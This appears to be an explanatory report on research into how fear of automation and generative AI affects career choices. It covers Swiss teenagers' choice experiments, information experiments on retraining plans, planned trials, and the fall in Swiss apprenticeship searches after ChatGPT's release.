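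Each teenager chose three times between two unnamed occupations, each of which would take several years of training. The occupations differed in four features:

| Feature | Levels on the cards |
|---|---|
| Monthly pay before tax | CHF 6,500, 7,000 or 7,500 |
| Risk that technology will completely replace the occupation within five years | 10%, 30% or 50% |
| Share of tasks done with generative AI | 10%, 40% or 70% |
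| Regular training outside working hours is common | Yes or no |

On average, the teenagers wanted CHF 853 a month more to accept 20 points more automation risk. That is 12.2% of CHF 7,000, roughly the median full-time monthly salary for Swiss workers aged 35 to 45. They wanted only CHF 113 more, or 1.6%, to accept 20 points more AI use. They therefore minded the risk of being replaced much more than working with AI.

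These averages can help predict choices. In one pair, both occupations involved continuing education. The first paid CHF 7,000, with 10% risk and 10% AI use, and the second paid CHF 7,500, with 30% risk and 70% AI use. The average teenager would have wanted CHF 853 for the extra risk and three times CHF 113 for the extra AI use, or about CHF 1,190 in total. The second occupation paid only CHF 500 more, so the average teenager would have turned it down.

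The price of risk stayed within a fairly narrow range when the researchers changed their methods. It was CHF 780 when they allowed preferences for different features to be correlated, and CHF 912 when they left out teenagers who had answered very quickly. Teenagers who had already committed themselves by starting an apprenticeship put almost the same price on risk (CHF 848) as those still at school (CHF 852).

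Teenagers who wanted to work with their hands asked for more pay to accept the risk of automation, CHF 1,127 compared with CHF 787 for other teenagers. They also disliked working with AI more than the others did. They may already be drawn to trades they expect AI to change less, but the experiment did not test this.

The teenagers would give up CHF 639 a month, or 9.1% of pay, for continuing education, about as much as they would give up to avoid 15 points of automation risk. This is surprising, because the cards described training outside working hours, which would take up free time. The teenagers may have seen it as a way to keep their skills valuable. They may also have assumed the employer would pay for it, though the cards did not specify this.

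### When is working with AI welcome?

Teenagers disliked AI on average, but their view depended on whether it came with a higher risk of replacement. Gschwendt and colleagues measured this by adding interactions to their model, which let the value of one feature depend on another. When automation risk stayed the same and there was no continuing education, teenagers would give up CHF 101 a month for 20 points more AI use. When risk also rose by 20 points, the value of the extra AI use fell by CHF 218, so they would instead give up CHF 117 a month to avoid it.

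The table shows how much the extra AI use was worth to girls and boys, in CHF a month. A minus sign means they wanted more pay to accept it. These amounts don't include the pay teenagers wanted for the extra risk.

| Occupation with 20 points more AI use | All | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk, no continuing education | +101 | +58 (not clearly different from zero) | +142 |
| Same risk, with continuing education | +157 | +116 | +194 |
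| 20 points more risk, no continuing education | −117 | −183 | −56 |
| 20 points more risk, with continuing education | −61 | −125 | −4 (not clearly different from zero) |

Continuing education made AI more acceptable to both sexes but didn't fully offset a higher risk of replacement. Promising training may therefore do little to attract teenagers to an occupation they expect to disappear.

The finding that teenagers welcome AI even without continuing education is less certain than the others. In a more flexible model, which let risk, AI use and continuing education interact, teenagers valued extra AI use without continuing education or added risk at only CHF 13, with a wide margin of error. Extra AI use was still clearly more attractive when it came with continuing education.

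Teenagers' preferences also depended on how much AI an occupation used. When AI was used for between 10% and 40% of tasks, they would give up CHF 215 a month for a 20-percentage-point increase in its use, but between 40% and 70%, they wanted CHF 462 more a month to accept the same increase. Gschwendt and colleagues suggest that moderate use may signal that human skills remain central, while heavy use may raise fears of losing skills or becoming easy to replace. The teenagers weren't asked for their reasons, so they may simply have thought that an occupation with so much AI would be dull.

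Girls were more averse than boys to both automation risk and AI use. They wanted CHF 920 in extra pay to accept 20 points more automation risk, while boys wanted CHF 790. For 20 points more AI use, girls wanted CHF 187 and boys CHF 49. The gap was wider at high levels of AI use, where girls wanted CHF 633 and boys CHF 329. School grades, choice of educational track and preferences for manual or social work did not explain the difference in attitudes to AI.

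In both experiments, women and girls wanted slightly more extra pay than men and boys did to accept automation risk. The difference was less than 1% of median pay for each 10-point increase in risk.

### Is the price higher than the expected loss?

If people lost all their pay when technology replaced their occupation, 10 more percentage points of risk would cost them 10% of their pay on average, and 20 more points would cost 20%. Risk-neutral people, who care only about the average outcome, would give up at most that much to avoid the extra risk. The adults would give up 17% to avoid 10 points, which is well above this limit, while the teenagers would give up 12.2% to avoid 20 points, which is well below it.

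A higher salary differs from insurance in one important way. People pay for insurance whatever happens, but they receive a higher salary only for as long as the occupation exists. Even a risk-neutral person would therefore want a raise of more than 10% to accept 10 points more risk of losing everything. If the risk rises from *p* to *q*, and replacement would cost a share *L* of the original pay, the raise they need is

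raise = *L* × (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *q*)

The top of the fraction, multiplied by *L*, is the extra expected loss. The bottom is the probability that the occupation survives and the worker receives the higher salary. If the risk rises from 30% to 45% and replaced workers would lose all their pay, the raise is 0.15 / 0.55, or about 27%.

The next table applies this formula to the steps in risk shown on the cards. It also shows the raise a risk-averse person would want, assuming logarithmic utility, which means that halving someone's pay does the same harm whether they are rich or poor.

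| Who is choosing and what they expect to lose | Adults' cards, 30% to 45% | Adults' cards, 45% to 60% | Teenagers' cards, 10% to 30% | Teenagers' cards, 30% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, all pay | 27% | 38% | 29% | 40% |
| Risk-neutral, half of pay | 14% | 19% | 14% | 20% |
| Risk-averse, half of pay | 21% | 30% | 22% | 32% |
| Average result in the experiment | 20% | 31% | 12% | 12% |

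The teenagers' result is the same for both steps because Gschwendt and colleagues estimated a single average. The adults' results are percentages of the median Swiss salary. The salaries on the adults' cards were higher, averaging CHF 105,000 across the four levels, and the results would be 16% and 26% of that average.

By this stricter calculation, the adults asked for no more than a risk-neutral person who expected to lose everything would. But total loss is an extreme assumption, since many people whose occupation disappears could find other work. The formula also counts the loss as immediate, although an occupation replaced within ten years may provide several years of pay first. Under more realistic assumptions, the adults' answers seem to exceed the expected loss of pay.

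Risk aversion could explain this. A person who expected to lose half their pay, and was as risk-averse as the table assumes, would give almost the same answers as the adults did. The match doesn't prove that the adults reasoned this way, because a less risk-averse person who expected a larger loss could give the same answers. People who called themselves risk-seeking would give up less pay for safety, which is some direct evidence for risk aversion.

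People may also value work for more than its pay. Losing an occupation can mean losing colleagues, status and a sense of being good at something, none of which the calculation includes. Cattaneo and colleagues told respondents that their child would be equally satisfied in both careers, but didn't say how the child would feel if their occupation disappeared. Respondents may have given up pay partly to spare the child that experience.

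The teenagers asked for less than even a risk-neutral person would if they expected to lose half their pay. They may have assumed that they could retrain without losing much. Gschwendt and colleagues note that young people have more time to adjust and have invested less in their skills, and that younger adults in the earlier experiment were also willing to give up less pay for safety. But we can't be sure that age explains the whole difference, because the adults chose for someone else, considered a longer period, saw higher levels of risk, and had cards with much larger differences in pay.

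### A narrow range of pay

The teenagers never saw a pay difference of more than CHF 1,000 a month, or about 14% of the median salary. Larger differences had dominated choices in a pilot study, so the researchers narrowed the range to make the teenagers consider the other features.

This makes the price of risk less certain. A teenager who would refuse an extra 40 points of risk for CHF 1,000 might accept it for CHF 1,500, or might refuse it for any amount, and the cards can't show which. The estimates therefore depend on the assumption that preferences follow a regular pattern. The estimated average of CHF 853 for 20 points is within the range of pay on the cards, but the CHF 1,706 it implies for 40 points is not.

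The salary range can also affect how people judge the amounts. An extra CHF 500 may seem generous when the largest difference is CHF 1,000, but trivial when other jobs pay CHF 4,000 more. If so, teenagers would have given pay too much weight, and the estimate of how much they would give up to avoid automation risk would be too low. The adults' cards, with salaries from CHF 75,000 to CHF 130,000, were less likely to have this problem.

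### Would people make the same choice in real life?

People lose no pay by choosing a safer career in a hypothetical choice, so they may exaggerate how much they would give up. Earlier research found that people overstate what they would pay for public goods, such as nature conservation, when researchers ask them directly. Cattaneo and colleagues argue that the problem should be smaller here because they infer the amount from people's choices, and because most adults have experience choosing jobs.

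Two studies provide good evidence that hypothetical choice experiments can measure what people want from a job. Mas and Pallais found that people's preferences in a choice experiment about call-centre jobs closely matched those in a field experiment. Wiswall and Zafar found that students' hypothetical choices were strongly related to the education and jobs they later chose.

Applicants usually know what a job pays, but job advertisements don't give the probability that technology will replace the occupation. On the cards, this probability was one of only four facts, and respondents had to accept it as true. In real life, they would have to find a forecast and decide whether to believe it, and they might never think about the risk. The experiments therefore measure how much people would value a known difference in risk, not whether a forecast would change their plans.

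The wording may have influenced the teenagers too. Their cards called a 10% risk "minimal", 30% "moderate" and 50% "high". A 10% chance that a whole occupation will disappear within five years is not minimal, especially for someone who will spend three or four of those years in training. Teenagers who paid more attention to the words than the numbers might have reacted differently to percentages alone.

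People may also believe the risk is lower than the levels shown on the cards. Most of the US workers in SHRM's survey put their own risk no higher than the lowest level the teenagers saw. If the extra pay teenagers require is proportional to the difference in risk, an occupation they consider 5 points riskier than another would need to pay only about CHF 213 more a month, or 3% of the median salary. Many occupations differ in pay by more than that, so a teenager could fear automation and still have good reason to choose a riskier occupation that pays more.

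## Does information about automation change people's plans?

Telling workers how much of their job machines could do can make them more interested in training, but the effect is at most a few percentage points, and some studies found no effect. The main experiment on students measured what they expected to earn, not what they planned to study. None of these experiments followed people long enough to see whether they enrolled in a course or changed occupation.

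### Why not just compare anxious people with calm ones?

Workers who fear automation are much more likely to say they will retrain. For *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2022) surveyed 4,284 US workers aged 24 to 54 in March and April 2022. On average, respondents put their chance of losing their job to automation, robots or AI within ten years at about 35%. Golin and Rauh also combined intentions to retrain, switch occupation or join a union into a single index. The most fearful workers scored about one standard deviation higher on this index than workers with no fear, a large gap.

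A correlation between fear of automation and plans to retrain doesn't show that fear makes people retrain. Someone who is bored with a job may be pessimistic about its future and also plan to leave. Someone who gives high answers to every percentage question will appear both frightened and eager to retrain. Other traits could hide a real effect. Golin and Rauh suggest that workers who adapt slowly may fear automation more, and such workers may also be reluctant to retrain.

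An information experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random who reads a message. Bored and contented workers are then equally likely to read it, so any later difference between large groups of readers and non-readers should come from the message.

Golin and Rauh told a random half of their participants how workers in the same occupation had rated their own risk of losing their jobs to automation in a 2020 survey. About 55% of the people who received this information saw a figure higher than their own estimate.

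Among people with similar backgrounds and occupations, those who estimated their own risk as 100 points higher scored 0.87 standard deviations higher on the index. But learning that their risk was 100 points higher than they had estimated changed people's scores by almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about ±0.17.

People rarely move their estimate all the way to a new figure, so the two results are not directly comparable. In a German experiment, workers closed about 28% of the gap between their own estimate and the official one. If the Americans did the same, a message 100 points above their estimate would have raised it by 28 points. The correlation would then predict a rise of 0.24 standard deviations, which is still outside the margin of error. The comparison between anxious and calm workers therefore probably exaggerates how much fear changes plans.

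Random assignment shows how a message about automation changes workers' stated plans, but not why. A worker who reads that machines could do most of their tasks may become more afraid, think about training for the first time, or guess which answer the researchers want. Workers also may not carry out the plans they state.

### From a message to a belief

Information about automation changes a person's career only if it changes what they believe, they change their plans as a result, and they carry out the new plans. The effect can shrink or disappear at any of these steps.

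The first step worked well when people were badly wrong about their own occupation. *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, 2023) surveyed 3,012 employed people in Germany in May and June 2022. Participants estimated the share of their occupation's core tasks that machines could do. A randomly chosen group then saw a figure from the research institute that also supplied the estimates for the experiment on German tax advisers. The figure described what technology could do in 2019, not the chance that the occupation would disappear.

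About two-thirds of participants had underestimated the share of their occupation's core tasks that machines could do. In occupations where that share was at least half, the median guess was 30% and the median official figure was 75%. Workers in these occupations who saw the official figure put the share for their own job 12.9 percentage points higher than those who did not, and their concern about their professional future was 0.16 standard deviations higher. In less automatable occupations, seeing the figure barely changed either answer.

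News about AI can also make students less confident about their starting pay. Huseynov (2023), in *ChatGPT and the Labor Market*, recruited 716 US students online in 2023 and had each read either a hopeful or a gloomy excerpt from the same magazine article about ChatGPT and work. Before and after reading, students estimated their chance of a starting salary above $59,600, the median for new graduates. On average, the second estimate was about 90% of the first after the gloomy excerpt and 96% after the hopeful one.

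The clearest result is the six-point difference between the two excerpts. Every student read something about AI, so the fall after the hopeful excerpt could mean that any discussion of ChatGPT unsettles students, or just that they answered more cautiously the second time. A group that read about an unrelated subject would have helped distinguish these explanations.

The salary students expected, in dollars, did not change in either group. A student can still expect to earn $70,000 but be less sure of it, and so see a greater chance of earning less than $59,600.

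Huseynov also found that bad news influenced students' beliefs more than good news, though the difference was clear only among students outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Students saw that a fact-checking outlet had given the magazine a 76% accuracy rating, and Huseynov treated this as the chance that the excerpt was right about their prospects. On that assumption, a student who initially saw a 50% chance of good prospects should have moved to 76% after good news or 24% after bad. Huseynov's estimates imply moves to about 58% and 30%.

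This part of the study is weak. It left out a third of the students because they had become less confident after good news or more confident after bad news. A magazine's accuracy rating is also poor evidence of whether an article correctly predicts one student's salary.

Reassuring messages about automation can make people less worried about rising unemployment without making them much less worried about their own jobs. In *The End of Work Feels Near* (2023), Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg surveyed 5,147 workers aged 18 to 55 in the United States and Germany in February and March 2019. One randomly chosen group read that digital technology does not necessarily reduce employment, along with a published finding that the number of hours worked had held steady as its use increased. Their concern about rising unemployment was 0.15 standard deviations lower than that of people who read nothing.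 Their concern about their own jobs was only slightly lower, and that difference could have been due to chance.

Worries about mass unemployment and about one's own job were barely correlated (below 0.1), so someone who stops expecting mass unemployment may feel no safer at work. Another group read that robots had shifted work from less qualified to more qualified people. That message changed little, probably because most people already believed it.

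Arntz and colleagues questioned 2,225 of the Americans again a month later. People who had read the reassuring message were no longer clearly less worried about unemployment than the others, mainly because the others had become less worried too. Between the two surveys, the comedian John Oliver had made much the same argument in a television episode about automation. The effect of the message may have faded, or the programme may have given the others the same information.

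### From a belief to a plan

The German workers who learned that their occupation was highly automatable also changed their plans. Lergetporer and colleagues asked workers how likely they were to take at least 120 hours of further training within two years. In highly automatable occupations, the average answer was 37.6% among workers who weren't given the information and 4.6 percentage points higher among those who were. The information also raised the stated likelihood of retraining for another occupation by 5.2 points. In less automatable occupations, it didn't clearly change either answer.

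Dividing the 4.6-point change in plans by the 12.9-point change in belief gives about 0.36. This suggests that workers become about a third of a percentage point more likely to plan further training for each extra percentage point of their job they think machines can do. This estimate is rough because it assumes the message influenced plans only through that belief.

However, when Lergetporer and colleagues asked the informed workers which occupation they would retrain for, they named occupations about as automatable as those chosen by everyone else. The informed workers had learned only about their own occupation. Information like this can make people want to change occupations without helping them choose a new one.

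In Golin and Rauh's study, by contrast, workers who learned that their risk of automation was at least 50 points higher than they had estimated rated themselves 9.3 points more likely to join or stay in a union, but did not plan more retraining or changes of occupation. They seem to have preferred to protect their current jobs.

The reassuring message from Arntz and colleagues did not, on average, change workers' willingness to train, switch occupation or accept lower pay. In a 2024 version of the paper, they conclude that information campaigns are unlikely to change labour market behaviour in a clear direction, partly because people draw different conclusions from the same facts.

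| Study and survey date | Message | Effect on beliefs | Effect on plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arntz and colleagues, 2019 | Technology need not reduce total employment | Concern about unemployment fell by 0.15 standard deviations | None on average |
| Golin and Rauh, 2022 | Other workers' estimates of job loss in one's occupation | No second estimate of own risk among the outcomes | No clear change in retraining, but more interest in unions after bad news |
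| Lergetporer and colleagues, 2022 | Share of tasks in one's occupation that machines could do | Estimate for own job rose by 12.9 points in highly automatable occupations | Likelihood of further training rose by 4.6 points in the same occupations |
| Huseynov, 2023 | Gloomy rather than hopeful article about ChatGPT | Confidence in above-median pay was about 6 points lower, relative to its starting level | Not measured |

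### Why did German workers respond when Americans did not?

The results may differ partly because the German message was mostly bad news, while the American one was a mixture of good and bad. But even the Americans who received very bad news did not plan more retraining, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The two messages also had different practical implications. If machines can do half of a worker's tasks, the job may change, and training can prepare the worker for the new version. If the whole job is likely to disappear, the worker has less reason to get better at it. Among German workers who had not seen the official figure, interest in further training rose with the share of tasks they thought machines could do, up to about 50%, and then fell, while interest in retraining for another occupation kept rising. By the same logic, the American message should have made people more interested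 in switching occupations, but it did not.

The Americans may have doubted the figures, which were only other workers' guesses. Golin and Rauh told some people that the numbers came from expert economists at the University of Oxford, and told others that they came from people in similar jobs. The stated source made no clear difference to people's employment plans.

Cost is another possible reason. Since 2020, Germany's Federal Employment Agency has been able to pay up to the full cost of courses longer than 120 hours, depending on the company's size. American workers may have had less reason to expect such help. After very bad news, they tended to favour more public spending on adult training, although their own plans had not changed. This could be because they wanted to retrain but could not afford it, though Golin and Rauh did not ask about that.

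Even in Germany, 45% of workers said that money kept them from training, 45% said they lacked their employer's support, and 35% said they lacked time. Giving workers information about automation did not change any of these answers. Earlier studies found that the employees most at risk from automation did the least work-related learning, as Jansen, Janssen and colleagues (2025) note in *Why are employees most susceptible to automation least likely to retrain?*. Ignorance of the risk may explain some of this, but workers who understand the risk still need money and time to train.

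People also have to believe that training works. About three-quarters of the German workers thought it was a good way to cope with economic change. In the United States, *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* compares people who took publicly funded training between 2012 and 2024 with similar people who received only help with their job search. Workers from occupations with low AI exposure earned consistently more after training. The gains for workers from highly exposed occupations rose sharply over the period, so people who judge retraining by their colleagues' results from ten years ago may be too pessimistic.

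Students might respond more strongly than workers, because they can change direction before they have finished training. These experiments can't show whether they do, because Huseynov did not ask students whether they would change their major, and the other three studies surveyed people who were mostly well past their first job. Lergetporer and colleagues found that their message affected training plans only among workers under 60. This fits the idea that people respond when they have years left to benefit from training, but it isn't evidence about beginners in particular.

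The results may also be out of date. Three of the four surveys took place before ChatGPT's release, and all four took place before AI systems could complete long tasks by themselves. Workers who now see AI do parts of their job may underestimate it less, and an official figure would then surprise fewer of them.

### From a plan to an action

At the end of their survey, Lergetporer and colleagues offered participants more information about courses and funding. Only 38.6% accepted, and those who had learned about their occupation's risk of automation were no more likely to accept. People who say they are more likely to train may therefore not follow through, although some who declined the information may already have known where to find courses.

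Workers also seem to overstate their training plans. Even without the information, German workers on average put their chance of taking at least 120 hours of further training within two years at about 41%. But most further training in Germany takes place inside companies, where it lasts 29 hours on average. If workers overstate their plans, the information may have increased actual training by less than the survey suggests.

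A Dutch experiment shows that information about job prospects can influence what young people study. In *Correcting Beliefs about Job Opportunities and Wages*, de Koning, Dur and Fouarge (2026) gave pupils facts about job prospects as part of a widely used career guidance programme. The study covered 28,186 pupils in 243 pre-vocational secondary schools. The information made pupils' beliefs more accurate and led them to prefer occupations with better prospects. Official records for up to seven years afterwards show that they chose and graduated from programmes that led to better job opportunities and higher hourly wages.

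The Dutch pupils received facts about wages and vacancies, not forecasts about AI. Such forecasts are less certain, so pupils might reasonably give them less weight. The Dutch pupils also had a choice to make and learned about other occupations they could choose, whereas the German workers learned only about their current occupation.

### Trials that could follow students further

Several trials registered in 2026 could test the same chain for AI. In *Adapting to AI*, Chuan et al. (2026) plan to recruit about 3,000 undergraduates at a large state university. They plan to link the students' survey answers to university records of the courses they take, the majors they declare and whether they graduate, and to data on their later jobs.

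Half of the students will explore an interactive chart that ranks occupations by AI exposure and talk to a chatbot that has information about AI's effects on those occupations. The other half will see the same occupations grouped by first letter and talk to a chatbot that gives general career advice. Both groups will therefore think about careers, and only the information about AI should differ.

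Chuan et al. expect to detect effects as small as 0.072 standard deviations, or about 3 percentage points for a major that one student in five would otherwise choose. By a standard calculation for two groups of 1,500, an effect of that size would be statistically significant only about half the time. The trial could reliably detect a change of about 4 points, or somewhat less if students' earlier answers help predict their choices. If information about AI changes the share of students choosing a major by only a point or two, the trial could easily miss it.

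A Danish trial will test whether students react differently to the same facts depending on what they think AI does to jobs. Cullen et al. (2026), in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice*, plan to email more than 100,000 people who are about to finish upper secondary school or finished within the past three years. Some will read that AI may improve job opportunities in exposed fields, and others that it may worsen them. Separately, a random half will learn what share of tasks AI can already do in two fields they are considering, such as gardening and economics. A high share might attract students to a field if they read the hopeful account and put them off if they read the gloomy one. Cullen et al. say they may link the answers to records of applications and enrolment.

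Lepage, Li and Zafar (2026), in *Labor-Market Information and College Major Intentions*, plan a smaller trial with 600 to 800 undergraduates. It will give students information about recent graduates' experiences at work, not about AI, and will measure only what the students intend to study.

Two other planned trials do concern AI. Lorenz and Meyer (2026), in *Career Choices under Incomplete Information*, will give students in Germany information about demand for workers, AI exposure or both, then follow their careers through official records. Huang, Mao and Shi (2026), in *AI Information and High School Students' College Major Choices*, will compare 40 classrooms in two Chinese high schools but will record only the majors students intend to choose.

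None of these five trials has posted results, and the registry lists them all as "in development". The Danish trial could be the first to show whether information about AI changes enrolment, since its survey is due to finish at the end of 2026. Chuan et al. plan to continue theirs until 2036, long enough to see where many of the students end up working.

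## Did the arrival of ChatGPT change which apprenticeships young people looked for?

Goller and colleagues found that Swiss teenagers' searches for apprenticeships fell by about 8% after ChatGPT's release. The drop was much larger for occupations based on mental work than for manual ones, but the number of apprenticeship contracts did not fall.

### A choice made a year ahead

A Swiss apprentice usually works for an employer while attending vocational school, and qualifies for one occupation. In summer 2025, about 46,700 school leavers went straight into vocational training and 31,200 into general upper secondary schools, according to gfs.bern's *Nahtstellenbarometer August 2025* (2025), a survey for the Swiss government. Nearly all company apprentices had first tried out an occupation at a firm, and about four in five had done so more than once.

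Firms advertise apprenticeships, teenagers apply, and the two sides sign a contract, as in an ordinary labour market. Training starts after the summer holidays, and teenagers typically begin looking about a year earlier. Firms sign the first contracts in October or November and the most in spring. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, when many teenagers hoping to start in summer 2023 were still deciding.

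Of the apprentices who started in 2023, 73% told gfs.bern that they had begun applying about a year or more before they started. They first applied before ChatGPT existed, although they could still have changed their minds after its release.

### From search logs to percentages

Most Swiss training firms advertise on the national apprenticeship platform. Users search for an occupation within a chosen area, see which firms have openings and get their contact details. People who only want to read about an occupation can use other sites, so a search here suggests interest in an actual apprenticeship. Goller and colleagues counted daily searches for each occupation in each of Switzerland's 26 cantons from January 2021 to June 2023.

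A simple comparison of the periods before and after the launch would be misleading, because searches follow the school year and drop at Christmas. The researchers therefore estimated a model of this form:

log(searches) = *b* × after + month + year + occupation + weekday + holidays

"After" is 0 before the launch and 1 from then on, so *b* measures the change after the launch. The month terms account for the usual seasonal pattern, the year terms for the changing number of school leavers, and the occupation terms for differences in popularity between occupations. The researchers also adjusted for days when hackers attacked the platform.

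Because the model uses logarithms, a coefficient *b* means a percentage change of *e*^*b* − 1. For small effects this is close to *b*, so a coefficient of −0.079 means a fall of 7.6%. The gap is wider for larger effects, so −0.184 means a fall of 16.8%, not 18.4%.

| Occupations | Coefficient | Change in searches |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.079 | −7.6% |
| Mainly manual | −0.054 | −5.3% |
| Mainly cognitive | −0.142 | −13.2% |
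| Routine manual | −0.030 | −3.0% |
| Non-routine manual | −0.065 | −6.3% |
| Routine cognitive | −0.184 | −16.8% |
| Non-routine cognitive | −0.118 | −11.1% |
| Lowest quarter for local-language requirements | −0.053 | −5.2% |
| Highest quarter for local-language requirements | −0.151 | −14.0% |
| Lowest quarter for maths requirements | −0.127 | −11.9% |
| Highest quarter for maths requirements | −0.061 | −5.9% |

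Teenagers seem to have turned away from the work that chatbots most obviously do. Searches for apprenticeships fell most in occupations that need strong language skills and least in those that need strong maths. Overall, searches for routine and non-routine occupations fell almost equally, although earlier automation had mainly affected routine work.

Swissinfo's *Swiss youth in vocational training seek jobs less prone to automation* reports that interest fell 18% for office and commercial roles and 3% for manual, routine work. These figures match the two routine coefficients in the table, read directly as percentages. Daniel Goller told Swissinfo that interest had dropped "in favour of manual trades like masonry". Searches for manual occupations also fell, but they made up a larger share of the smaller total.

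The percentages are also less exact than they look. The data set has 4,611,880 entries, which equals 196 occupations times 26 cantons times 905 days, so it appears to include every combination, even on days when nobody searched. Each entry counts equally, so a rare trade in a small canton has as much influence as commercial training in Zurich, and the 8% is not the fall in the total number of searches.

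Zero has no logarithm, so researchers often add one to every count before taking logs. If Goller and colleagues did this, a fall from two searches to one would be treated as a fall from three to two, or 33% instead of 50%. That would understate the fall most in occupations with few searches. If manual occupations typically have fewer searches than cognitive ones, adding one could explain part of the difference between their measured declines.

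Routine cognitive work has the least precise estimate of the four task groups. The group covers only 20 occupations by the same division, and the margin of error runs from a fall of about 5% to a fall of about 27%. The estimate isn't clearly different from the one for non-routine cognitive work.

### Did ChatGPT cause the fall?

As a check, the researchers looked for an effect in the ten weeks before the launch and found none. Searches began to fall as soon as ChatGPT came out, and the fall grew over the following weeks. After the fourth week, the fall was clearly larger for cognitive occupations than for manual ones. A slow decline already under way in autumn would not produce this pattern, but another event in December could.

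Controlling for year makes such an event harder to rule out. All of 2023 came after the launch, so if "year" means calendar year, this control absorbs anything that made 2023 different, including ChatGPT. The 8% figure then depends on how unusual December 2022 was, and the only other December in the data is December 2021. The published margin of error is small, but it reflects differences between occupations, not the chance that one of the two Decembers was unusual. For example, the football World Cup ran until 18 December 2022 and may have distracted teenagers from applying for apprenticeships.

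The pandemic could also have distorted the comparison. In gfs.bern's surveys, the share of apprentices who had begun applying only about three months earlier fell from 21% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. As applications returned to their normal, earlier timing, more teenagers may have finished searching by winter. But that should have caused a gradual decline rather than one that started in a particular week.

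There is no sign that employers cut the number of advertised places, which could also have reduced searches. The number of vacancies did not clearly change after the launch, with a margin of error from about 5% fewer to 13% more. After adjusting for vacancies, the estimated fall in searches was still about 8%. This check covers all occupations together, so it would miss a cut in commercial places that was offset by growth elsewhere.

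ChatGPT could have affected interest in every occupation, so no group of occupations can show what would have happened without it. Manual occupations come closest, but teenagers who are unsure which skills will last may put off choosing any occupation, including a manual one. Goller and colleagues therefore put their direct comparison of manual and more exposed occupations in an appendix and warned that its assumptions probably don't hold.

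Searches for cognitive occupations fell by about 8% relative to manual ones. A World Cup can't easily explain that difference, so the shift between occupations is better evidence of an effect of ChatGPT than the overall fall in searches.

A reform of commercial training is a more serious rival explanation for that shift. The reform took effect in 2023, so it applied to the teenagers who were searching that winter. Swissinfo reports that it requires apprentices to learn two foreign languages. Searches fell by about 15% in the quarter of occupations with the highest foreign-language requirements, compared with 5% in the lowest quarter, so some teenagers may have been avoiding French or English lessons rather than AI. But the government had planned the reform long before ChatGPT came out, so it doesn't explain why the fall began then.

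Many Swiss teenagers fear that technology will make their skills obsolete, so an effect on their apprenticeship searches is plausible. In gfs.bern's 2024 survey, according to Swissinfo, over 40% of respondents aged 14 to 17 worried that digitalisation could make their skills irrelevant, although only a quarter thought AI would reduce their job opportunities. In the later choice experiment, teenagers also minded the risk of being replaced much more than working with AI.

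### The published version

Goller and colleagues published a revised version of their study in *Labour Economics* in June 2025. It still finds a strong fall in searches in the short and medium term, especially for occupations with many cognitive tasks and high language requirements. The revision adds a difference-in-discontinuity method, which takes the sudden change at a particular date and subtracts the change measured where the event had no effect, often on the same date in another year. This can remove a drop that happens every December, but not one specific to December 2022.

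The 2023 version compared the searches with expert ratings of automation risk from a well-known 2017 study. Searches fell by 11% in occupations rated low-risk and by 7% in those rated high-risk, though a gap of that size could be chance. In the revised study, Goller and colleagues found that the searches matched the newest ratings of exposure to AI and language models, although those ratings did not yet exist when the teenagers searched.

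The match suggests that teenagers had a reasonable idea of what ChatGPT could do. They could have learned this from Swiss media, which had been publishing detailed examples of work it might replace. The match doesn't show that they were right to stay away, since high exposure doesn't necessarily lead to job losses.

### Why a search is not a contract

Searching is free and doesn't commit anyone to applying. The platform counts searches rather than people, so one anxious teenager who searches every evening can add more to the total than several who find a place at once. Many apprentices also find places elsewhere. Among those who started in 2023, 16% told gfs.bern they had found theirs through the official vacancy register, compared with 38% through personal contacts and 36% through job search engines.

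In earlier research, however, searches and contracts moved together. Goller and Wolter (2021) found that daily searches during the pandemic closely followed the number of contracts signed. In a later study, *Reaching for gold!*, they found that when some occupations gained in reputation, searches for them rose and significantly more apprentices signed contracts the following year. Based on this evidence, the 2023 version of the ChatGPT study suggested that contracts might follow searches again.

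In the published version, Goller and colleagues report that the fall in searches did not reduce the number of signed contracts. But they found evidence that the quality of applicants had declined, particularly for commercial employee apprenticeships, the type most widely offered in Switzerland.

These findings are consistent with each other if an occupation has more applicants than places. Suppose 150 teenagers compete for 100 places and 25 of them lose interest. Firms can still fill every place, but they have fewer people to choose from, and if the strongest applicants leave, the average recruit will be weaker. The number of contracts falls only when there are fewer applicants than places or when firms would rather leave a place empty than take a weak candidate.

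If fear of AI puts others off office jobs, a teenager who still wants one could benefit from less competition, but employers may be worse off. In gfs.bern's 2025 survey, 36% of firms that train apprentices said they often received applications from unsuitable candidates, and firms in information and communication technology (ICT) reported this most often. The result does not show whether the problem has grown since ChatGPT was released.

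### Did the shift last?

Commercial training has lost ground since 2023. Each year gfs.bern asks about 550 school leavers starting an apprenticeship which occupation they will learn.

| Share of new apprentices | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial employee | 18% | 18% | 17% | 17% | 20% | 20% | 14% | 12% |
| Healthcare assistant | 8% | 5% | 8% | 7% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
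| IT specialist | 3% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 4% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

With samples of this size, chance would rarely produce a fall from 20% to 12%. The timing also fits an effect of ChatGPT, because most apprentices who started in 2023 had begun applying before its release, while most who started in 2024 had not. The survey included slightly older pupils from 2023, but the share did not drop that year.

The reform of commercial training fits the timing nearly as well, since teenagers choosing places for 2024 could hear about it from the first apprentices to train under the new rules. Martina Mousson, a political scientist at gfs.bern, told Swissinfo that AI may have influenced the 2024 decline but that it was "still speculative" to say so definitively. IT training, which AI also threatens, shows no steady trend, although its shares are too small for the survey to measure well.

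The survey and the finding that contracts did not fall cover different people and periods, which may explain why they seem to contradict each other. The survey includes only 14- to 17-year-olds who have just left school, while many others start an apprenticeship later. The published study also came out before the apprentices of summer 2025 started.

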